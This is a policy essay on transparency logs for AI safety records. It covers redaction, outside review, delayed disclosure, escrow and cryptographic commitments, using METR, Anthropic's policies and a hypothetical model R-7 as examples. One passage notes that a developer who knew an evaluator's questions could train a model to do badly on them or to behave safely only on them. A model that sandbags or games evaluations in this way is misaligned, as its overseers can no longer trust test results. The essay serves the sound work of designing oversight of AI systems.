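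A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to read each review before publication and remove sensitive information. Anthropic changed nothing in the pilot review. For the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed since the previous model. METR told readers about the change and said the missing information did not affect its main conclusions. A safety log should require any reviewer to disclose such changes and say whether they affect the main conclusions, since otherwise a developer could redact the review without readers knowing.

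Anthropic could also veto publication of the 2026 reviews altogether. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to remove the general veto in future. Anthropic does not seem to have used the veto to silence criticism, since the review of the research section appeared even though it called the published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. But even an unused veto may lead a reviewer to soften a criticism to make sure the review comes out.

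### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to aim for as few redactions as possible. It will disclose the existence of each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reasons will often be "very high-level". The policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, but Anthropic may also use others.

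The policy keeps the four criteria from the pilot and promises a formal reviewer more freedom than METR had. Anthropic may withhold text from the reviewer only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewer must not reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days.

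The reviewing organisation must also have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, must approve the choice. Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust this power on 29 April, along with the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Reviews requested by the Trust may be private.

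Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because AI is doing the research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, calls this a very high bar. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

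A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. This definition is good because it covers hidden reasons for agreement, which the materiality criterion misses. But Anthropic's chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Trust decide whether a report fits it. At least 200 employees receive the full report and could object if the decision was wrong.

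The condition about capability is harder to justify. Under the same policy, R-7's developer could remove everything about its biology test without having to arrange a review, because a model can be dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research. The public needs an outside reader whenever the developer has hidden too much for the public to judge a safety claim itself.

### What happens when a reviewer objects

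The August 2026 Risk Report included a review by one of Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. Its review opened by acknowledging the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models.

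One of the review's three criticisms concerned redaction. Anthropic had withheld an entire incident that the model rated among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The review argued that the company could have published an account without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out.

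Thanks to the review, the public knows that something important is missing, which a redaction mark alone would not have shown. But it still doesn't know what happened and has no way to find out. Redacted certificates raised the same problem of recourse.

Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer because Anthropic trains it and decides what it can see. However, Claude could search the company's internal records for things missing from the draft, while METR had the reports, some other documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions. An outsider with the same access as Claude would be more credible, though a developer could reasonably hesitate to let outsiders search its staff's messages.

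The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) praised Anthropic for revealing a lot that it did not have to, and thought the Trust should at least request a review next time.

### A reviewer that can refuse

Unlike METR, the European Medicines Agency decides what a company may redact. It publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine in the European Union, and companies can propose to black out commercially confidential information. The agency reported that in its first year of publication, which began in October 2016, it accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed.

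The figure suggests that companies claim too much when they propose redactions, and that a reviewer who can refuse them makes a large difference. The figure may overstate the problem, because a company that expects refusals might ask for more than it needs. METR, by contrast, found every one of Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. Perhaps Anthropic redacts sparingly, or METR is more lenient than the agency. The comparison can't settle this, partly because Anthropic writes its reports voluntarily and can leave out what it doesn't want to publish, while a drug company has to give the agency the full report first.

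A reviewer of AI safety records should also be more cautious about some redactions than a drug regulator, whose mistaken release of a manufacturing detail loses a company money. If the reviewer wrongly publishes R-7's biology questions, nobody can take them back. It would make sense to let the reviewer overrule claims about trade secrets but only object publicly to claims about hazards, which a government body with the right expertise would then decide.

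The log should accept an entry at once, even while the two sides are arguing about a redaction. It should show the redaction as disputed and add the outcome later as a new entry. If the log refused entries during a dispute, a developer that wanted no record would have a reason to prolong it.

Reading everything would take too long. METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot, three on the Opus 4.6 reports and seven on the research section, partly because it was assessing the arguments as well as the cuts. For a log with many redacted entries, the reviewer could read a random sample. Suppose a developer logs 50 redacted entries in a year and has no good reason for redacting five of them. A reviewer who reads ten entries chosen at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. The developer would have to log the hashes of the full texts before anyone drew the sample, so that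 it could not rewrite an entry after learning that the reviewer would read it.

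## Delayed disclosure

A developer can also promise to publish the whole record later. The log immediately publishes either a notice that the record exists or a commitment to its exact text, and the full record is published after an agreed event. Readers can eventually judge the evidence for themselves instead of relying on a reviewer, and the developer has time to fix a weakness or launch a product first.

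Security researchers already delay disclosure of software flaws. They report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, give them time to write a patch, and then publish the details.

### What can trigger release

The simplest trigger is a fixed date, because anyone can tell when it has passed. Without one, outsiders have to keep asking. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that OpenAI had released its full technical report on an incident on 26 August 2026. They asked Anthropic whether it would publish a comparable report on three incidents of its own, and by what date. However, a fixed date may arrive while the information is still dangerous.

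A log could instead release a record when the developer repairs the flaw it describes. This delays publication while the flaw remains a danger, but a developer could keep the record secret by never making the repair. Policies on disclosing software flaws therefore usually set a deadline as well.

Disclosure could also wait until the developer retires the model. That would keep a test confidential while the developer still needs it for that model, but the developer decides when to retire the model and could keep selling it for years.

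A record could also stay hidden until the same capability is public elsewhere. If anyone can already get equivalent help with a weapon, hiding the record achieves little. But someone has to decide when that has happened, and the developer has a reason to say it hasn't.

### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic began making cryptographic commitments to unpublished software flaws before it had a ledger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described the company's new model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published on 7 April 2026, when maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. They included hashes of some of the unpublished reports and attack programs, and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes proved nothing about the files'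 contents, which "could be empty".

The ledger followed in May. According to Anthropic, each hash covers a file that names the affected project and gives the flaw's type, location in the code, description, technical details, severity ratings and steps to reproduce it. The file also contains a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic does not mention a salt, but a file this long is probably safe without one.

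Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After the report, it also shows the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic then publishes the file that was hashed.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. The company says it made the change because AI models can now help write patches, and because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months when other models are increasingly likely to find what one model has found.

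Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are close to a fix request 14 days beyond the usual deadline, and shortens the target to seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. If maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. It also reserves the right to change deadlines in unusual circumstances.

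When the ledger opened, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The ledger held 7,349 hashes.

The dashboard doesn't show a total for opened entries, so the best figures come from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 27 in June. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects by about the start of September.

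Anthropic has not always kept to its deadline. In June Garrity found ten entries that were still closed after 90 days, with another 168 due within a month. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue, but did not say how many. It gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days and said it would publish the reports on its dashboard under the new policy, starting on 1 January.

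The delay may be justified, since publishing an unpatched critical flaw could expose everyone who uses the software. But Anthropic sets the deadline, holds the files and decides whether to make an exception, so outsiders can complain about a delay but can't force disclosure.

### What outsiders could check

While an entry is closed, a reader can't tell which project it concerns or whether the flaw is real. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Schneier also found something "fishy" in the figures but could not identify the problem.

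Once entries were opened, outsiders could dispute them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) looks at 27 published flaws, eight of which the model had rated critical. After independent scoring and the maintainers' own reviews, only one was still rated critical. In September, Garrity found a similar gap among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers might understate the severity of flaws in their own software, but they also know how people use it.

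A search in December 2026 found no published account of an outsider checking an opened entry against its hash. Garrity compared totals and dates, and noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which could explain some of the difference.

A matching hash also wouldn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw. Anthropic takes each entry's date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. By September, Garrity had seen only two bulk updates to the ledger. To show that Anthropic had committed to a report by June, someone would need a copy of the ledger saved in June.

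The ledger's rule on withdrawals would be a more serious problem in a safety log. Anthropic never deletes a hash, but it can mark one as withdrawn if the finding was wrong, duplicated a known flaw or needed editing. An entry withdrawn before it opens still shows only its hash and date. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September, more than were marked as fixed.

Most of those may be harmless false alarms. But under the same rule, R-7's developer could withdraw its record of 9 October shortly before the opening date and log a more flattering version. A safety log should open withdrawn entries on their original schedule and show any correction beside them.

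### Project Zero's notices

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, publishes notices instead of hashes. Under a trial announced by Willis (2025), the team publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the recipient of the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. The team withholds technical details and demonstration code until later. For example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 and due for publication by 28 January 2027.

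Willis wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker might finish a patch months before a phone maker includes it in an update. A notice gives the phone maker a reason to ask the chip maker about the patch.

Each notice includes the deadline, so a missed one is easy to spot. The fields that Anthropic lists for a closed entry do not include a deadline. But unlike a hash, a notice does not prevent Project Zero from rewriting its report before publication. A safety log could publish both a notice and a hash, so that readers would know which model and test an entry concerned, when it was due to open, and that its text had not changed.

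Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because they would leave out anything the team believed would materially help someone find the flaw. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. If models often rediscover each other's findings, as Anthropic reports, an attacker could take a product's name from a notice and direct a model to search that product for the flaw. In a safety log, a notice that R-7 had taken a biology test would be less risky, but a notice that its safeguards might fail in French would reveal the weakness itself.

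Project Zero's record suggests that deadlines work. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let software companies choose when to publish flaws for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months or never came. By July 2025, after years of 90-day deadlines, only 95 of 2,131 flaws had become public before users could get a patch. The team had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they mostly cover flaws found by people, who find far fewer than Anthropic's models do.

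Google Project Zero will also shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

### Who holds the record

Project Zero can enforce its deadlines because it holds the reports, so a software company that wants a flaw kept secret can't stop the team from publishing it. But in a safety log, the developer would write the record and normally hold it, and might be embarrassed by it. If the developer refused to publish the record, the public would have only its hash.

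An outside escrow agent would solve part of this problem. The developer would give the agent the record and its salt on the day of the log entry. The agent would check that they produced the logged hash, so that the developer couldn't deposit an empty file. It would then publish them on the agreed date without asking permission.

The agent could also go bankrupt, give in to pressure or leak the record early. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share unpublished reports with third parties, partly because it has seen such arrangements increase the risk of leaks.

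The developer could reduce both risks by encrypting the record, giving a copy to each of five agents, and splitting the key so that any three agents could recover it. If each agent independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that fewer than three would remain is about 0.9%, compared with a 10% chance that a single agent would fail. A thief would have to obtain three parts of the key instead of one. But the failures might not be independent, since a court order could stop all five agents if they were in the same country.

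Audrey Tang's 2026 proposal would put an exact copy of the released AI system in escrow, with conditions for publication fixed in advance. Tang's example is that public models already surpass the system on every risk the developer tracks. Each version of a model would carry a hash as part of its public name. The developer would run its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can certify what it ran, and would keep complete transcripts.

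Outsiders could then check whether R-7 really scored 64, which an opened record can't prove. They could use the hash to confirm that they had the right model, ask it the same 120 questions, and have their own biologists grade the answers. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before publication to show that the committed model produced particular answers.

Publishing a model is a much bigger step than publishing a record, because nobody can recall the copies. Tang's condition limits the added danger, but it could delay publication indefinitely if R-7 stayed ahead in just one kind of risk. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when the condition was met. A more cautious arrangement would let a few approved laboratories test the escrowed copy without publishing it.

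### R-7 after 90 days and after a year

Suppose R-7 goes on sale three days after the developer logs its decision, and a new model, R-8, replaces it the following July. The developer keeps the whole record closed for either 90 days or 12 months.

| Date | Event | With a 90-day delay | With a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2026 | The developer decides to release R-7 | Closed | Closed |
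| 12 October 2026 | R-7 goes on sale | Closed | Closed |
| 7 January 2027 | 90 days have passed | Opens after 87 days of sales | Closed |
| 1 July 2027 | R-8 replaces R-7 | Open for 175 days | Closed |
| 9 October 2027 | 12 months have passed | Open | Opens 100 days after R-7's withdrawal |

With the shorter delay, customers learn in January that nobody had tested the safeguards in any language but English. They can stop using R-7, and a regulator can demand the missing tests while the model is still on sale. The disclosure does not help anyone harmed during the first 87 days.

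With the longer delay, the public learns of the omission only after R-7 is gone. By then the record can't affect any decision about R-7, though it could still support a fine or a lawsuit and might lead people to ask whether the developer had made the same mistake with R-8. The prospect of publication might have made the developer more careful in October 2026, but probably not much more if the managers expected to have left by then or the likely fine was small.

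A single delay for the whole record is therefore a poor choice. Because the developer can open fields separately, it could give each one its own trigger:

| Part of the record | When it should open |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, rule, score, decision and approver | When R-7 goes on sale |
| Reviewer's reason for dissenting | When the developer has tested and fixed the safeguards, or after 30 days at most |
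| Questions that are secret only to avoid spoiling the test | When the developer stops using the test |
| Questions that could help someone make a weapon | When the same information is already public, which may never happen |

The 30-day limit is a judgement based on how quickly someone could discover the weakness by trying another language. It would also give the developer a reason to run the missing tests soon.

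The dangerous questions are the hardest part, because the comparison with software flaws doesn't hold for them. Once most people have installed the patch for a software flaw, the details of the flaw are of little use to an attacker. Before then, as Carlini and colleagues point out, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack computers that haven't installed it, which is why Anthropic waits before publishing full details.

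A biological protocol may have no equivalent of a patch. If the R-7 questions and answers explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they could be just as useful to an attacker in October 2027 as in January. With a fixed disclosure date, the log's operator would have to either publish the hazardous material or break the promise to disclose it.

The questions could eventually become safe to publish if public models can answer them as well as R-7 can. Even then, answers checked by biologists would be more useful to a novice than a model's answers, some of which would be wrong. The log should set no opening date for these questions, but should require an independent expert to review their secrecy every year and publish the decision.

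## Which lessons of the certificate dispute apply to AI safety logs

Chrome rejected all requests for secrecy. That rule can't be used for a safety log, because some records, such as the R-7 test questions, could help someone make a weapon. But most of the arguments against redaction were about who hid the information and what other people could do about it, rather than what a hostname contained. Many of them apply to AI developers as well as to certificate authorities (CAs).

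### Developers would edit their own records

A CA that issued a bad certificate could also have hidden the name in the log entry. An AI developer would have even more control, because it would run the test, write the record and choose what to redact.

Companies that report on themselves may leave out material information, as AI developers have done when revising their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, identified every material change. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes under a strict standard and 30% under a lenient one, which gave credit for mentioning a commitment without saying how it had changed.

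The omissions also favoured the developers, since 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment went unidentified, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Carelessness would not obviously produce that difference. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the initial classification and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of the classifications.

Comparing the full texts of the old and new versions solves much of this problem. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced one revision in full, and its marked-up copy showed all five material changes. The company's other notes on that revision identified only three. California requires developers to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list every change. A safety log could store each version of a framework and generate the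 comparison automatically.

Sleevi's warning that redaction would become the default probably applies to AI safety logs too, though there is less evidence for it. Chase Bank hid the name of a public website for no benefit, but METR found few redactions in Anthropic's reports and accepted them all. Other developers promise to disclose less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that lets the developer decide what to tell governments about a dangerous model and does not commit the developer to publishing evaluation reports.

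Ayer proposed requiring full logging of domain names unless the owner publicly opted out. Similarly, each redaction in a safety log could expire after a year unless the developer renewed it and gave a reason. If the developer forgot, the text would become public. Hazardous text would need an exception, because publishing it by accident could be disastrous.

### Who could demand the original

A closed safety entry, like a redacted certificate, makes recourse difficult because the party under suspicion holds the original. If developers can hide text in a log, someone else must therefore have the right to read the hidden text.

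Giving the right people access to hidden records should be easier for AI. Much of the difficulty in 2016 was deciding who was entitled to see a hidden name, because domains change hands and an attacker might control one for an hour. Access to AI safety records could instead depend on holding an office, such as state attorney general, which an attacker can't gain by breaking into a web server. A law could name the official, auditor or laboratory entitled to read R-7's record before the developer wrote it.

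Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. A log could give each group a different version. Government officials might see everything, while other developers might see only a description of a danger that their own models might also pose.

Chrome's main objection to redaction is therefore less serious for safety records, but only if an outsider has the right to see the original. The laws in California and New York give nobody that right.

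### What must stay readable

In 2016, both sides of the certificate dispute accepted that the registered domain had to stay visible so that readers could tell whom an entry might concern. In a safety log, the developer's name, the model, the test and the date would serve that purpose.

Two published proposals set minimum disclosures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement under which a developer could block publication of an outside reviewer's findings, but the purpose and dates of the review would still become public. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* would have a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan, without having to explain how it achieved the capability.

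The second minimum is more useful for a safety log because it includes a result. A customer who knows only that somebody reviewed R-7 in October can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

### Dangerous tests

Someone who learns the name secret.example.com still has to find a flaw in the server, and the owner can fix the flaw or move the server to another name. R-7's questions and answers could help an attacker as soon as they were public, and the developer can't change the biology they describe. This difference is the best argument for allowing more confidentiality in a safety log than in a certificate log, and it makes a complete ban on redaction a bad rule for AI, even though the ban was reasonable for certificates.

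But the argument covers only a small part of the record. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses what developers should share with outside evaluators, from yes-or-no statements to full transcripts of their tests. It warns that detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and suggests redacting sensitive details that are not core to the results. Redaction would work for a transcript containing one stray piece of dangerous advice, but it doesn't settle the R-7 case, because the questions are both the most hazardous part of the record and the part a sceptical scientist would most want to see.

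Evaluators may also need to keep secrets from developers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew an evaluator's questions could train its model to do badly on them, or to behave safely only on them. This differs from the certificate dispute, in which CAs and their customers wanted secrecy but the people checking them did not.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first evaluation of a leading proprietary model that used cryptography to protect both sides, so the test's creators did not have to reveal their questions and the developer did not have to hand over its model. Both sides had to trust Google, whose services signed and verified the report on what the protected hardware had run. The method cannot handle the biggest models until it is extended to large groups of machines.

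If an outside laboratory tested R-7 in this way, the log could contain a hash of questions that the developer had never seen. The questions would stay secret without the developer deciding what to hide. This would be harder to do for R-7 than for an automatically graded test, because two biologists have to read the answers.

### Records that outsiders never see

Hiding a name in a certificate log was never very secure, because anyone who connected to the server could log its full certificate. In the discussion that Sleevi opened, Kane York mentioned that developers of the browser extension HTTPS Everywhere were working on a feature to submit every publicly trusted certificate its users encountered. An employee who switched it on could publish the names of the company's private servers by visiting them.

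Nobody comes across a safety record by using R-7. Customers can test the model, but only with its safeguards on, while the developer may have tested it with them off. A safety record could therefore stay secret for years unless an employee leaked it.

Information withheld from an AI safety log is likely to stay secret, which makes confidentiality more valuable to a developer with a real hazard to conceal. But a dishonest redaction is also likely to last, whereas a CA that hid too much always risked someone finding the full certificate and exposing it. On balance, this difference weakens the case for letting developers keep closed records without supervision, and is a good reason to require them to deposit a copy with an outsider.

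### Releasing a model without a log entry

Chrome could enforce its ruling against redaction by warning users away from websites like Chase's, but no software blocks R-7 from running when its log entry is missing or blank.

*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, describes a similar weakness in model cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Disclosing safeguards is effective only if developers can't release models without them, and currently they can. Disclosure can also help offenders find the models with the weakest safeguards.

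A log that could not block a release would depend on developers' willingness to take part. In 2016 Bowen argued that an over-redacted entry should not count as worse than no entry, since most CAs did not have to log anything. Sleevi replied that he was thinking ahead to a time when every CA would have to log every certificate. Bowen's argument applies well to a voluntary safety log, because an R-7 entry without its questions is much better than no entry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly suggests that redaction rights could make developers more willing to accept outside reviewers.

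The lack of enforcement therefore strengthens the case for confidentiality, but only as a concession to get developers to join. If a law made logging compulsory, developers would no longer need that concession to join.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a law under which national governments would keep databases of the most advanced models, and developers would have to report each qualifying model before releasing it to the public.

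It might also be enough for several governments and large companies to refuse to buy models without complete log entries. Developers would then have a strong reason to provide them, and customers who had never heard of the log would benefit too. Sleevi compared Certificate Transparency to herd immunity because it can similarly protect everyone as long as a sizeable number of browsers check the logs.

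### Recognising a false score

A domain's owner can recognise a false certificate for that domain, but nobody outside the company can recognise a false score for R-7. *Transparency Logs*, by transparency.dev, compares an unread log to security cameras that nobody watches. False entries in a safety log could go unnoticed even if many people read it, because the readers wouldn't be able to tell that they were false.

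Experience with certificates suggests that publishing a score can be useful even if outsiders can't confirm it. Strangers spotted Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 just because the entries made no sense.

Readers of a safety log would have to rely on this kind of reasoning all the time. They could compare R-7's score with the previous model's, with other developers' results on similar tests, and with what users had gotten R-7 to do. They would know less to begin with than a domain owner does, so they would need more fields to be readable, which weakens the case for confidentiality.

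Another solution is for someone other than the developer to vouch for the score. *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure Talk and Outline* proposes "Neural Certificate Authorities", which would help auditors share evaluation results in certificates that nobody could secretly alter. An auditor that had run the R-7 test would know whether the logged score was false, much as a domain owner can recognise a false certificate for their domain. But the auditor, like a CA, could be careless or dishonest.

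### The R-7 entry, field by field

The table applies these comparisons to the R-7 entry. Some fields are split in two because a description that is safe to publish and a sensitive detail need different treatment. The last column names published proposals that support part of a recommendation. "Inference" means the recommendation rests only on the comparison with certificates and the reasons given here.

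| Part of the entry | Treatment | Reason | Strongest objection | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Public at once | Shows whether the decision came before the release | Competitors may guess that a launch is near | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for the dates of outside reviews |
| Model identifier | Code name public at once, product name at release | Connects all the entries about one model | Users can't confirm that they have the same model | Inference |
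| Framework version and rule | Public at once, with a hash of the framework | Fixes the standard that the developer must meet | The developer can write a weak rule | Zhu, for listing every change to a framework |
| Test name | Public at once | Reveals repeated or missing tests | Shows which dangers the developer is investigating | Inference |
| Score | Committed at once, opened at release or after 90 days, whichever is earlier | Shows whether the developer followed its rule | Outsiders can't confirm it | Foundation for American Innovation, for disclosing that a model has reached a capability |
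| Decision and approver's job title | Opened with the score | Shows who was responsible for applying the rule | Critics may harass the approver | Inference |
| Test method | Summary public at release, full version reviewed by an outsider | Readers need it to interpret the score | Competitors may copy a new method | The STREAM reporting standard, for publishing a summary |
| Questions and answers that are not hazardous | Committed at once, opened when the test retires | Earlier publication could spoil the test | The developer may never retire it | Inference |
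| Hazardous questions and answers | Committed at once, may stay closed, with a yearly outside review | Publication could help someone make a weapon | The public can't repeat the test | *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, for redacting some sensitive details |
| Existence of a dissent | Opened with the decision | Warns readers that reviewers disagreed | Reviewers may stop recording dissent | Inference |
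| Reason for the dissent | Opened after a fix, or 30 days after release at most | Customers need to know about untested safeguards | Offenders may exploit the weakness | Inference |

The framework needs a hash because a version number may not identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a file at the same web address, or under the same version label, without giving the new text its own identifier. If R-7's developer did this with version 3.2, the hash would show which text applied on 9 October.

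Users could check the model's identity if the developer also committed to the model itself and supplied zero-knowledge proofs like those Tang suggests. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* points out, this would prevent a company from secretly switching models after an audit. Without these proofs, readers of the log could still see whether the developer had followed its rule for build 318, even if they couldn't prove that they were using that build.

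The 90-day limit on the score is for models that the developer never sells. Without it, a developer could hide a bad result indefinitely by keeping the model for its own staff. The Foundation for American Innovation favors telling the public sooner, when the developer first observes the capability. A delay gives the developer time to repeat a surprising test and add safeguards, but 90 days is a judgement, and a shorter limit might be better. Competitors could learn from a score of 64 that a certain capability was possible, but they would learn little about how to achieve it.

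The objection about dissent is more serious, because a reviewer who expects customers to read a disagreement within weeks may mention it privately to a colleague instead of recording it. The log should withhold reviewers' names, and the developer could ask every reviewer to record a vote so that objecting did not require a special step. Some reviewers would still vote for release to avoid trouble. But if the log hid every dissent, customers would not know that nobody had tested R-7's safeguards in French.

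The main danger with the hazardous questions is that a developer will use the label too freely. The outside reviewer should be able to reject the label, and an approved laboratory should be able to repeat the test with the closed questions. If no qualified outsider has read them, the log should mark the score as unverified. A large customer could then ignore the score, as Chrome ignores a promise from a log it doesn't trust.
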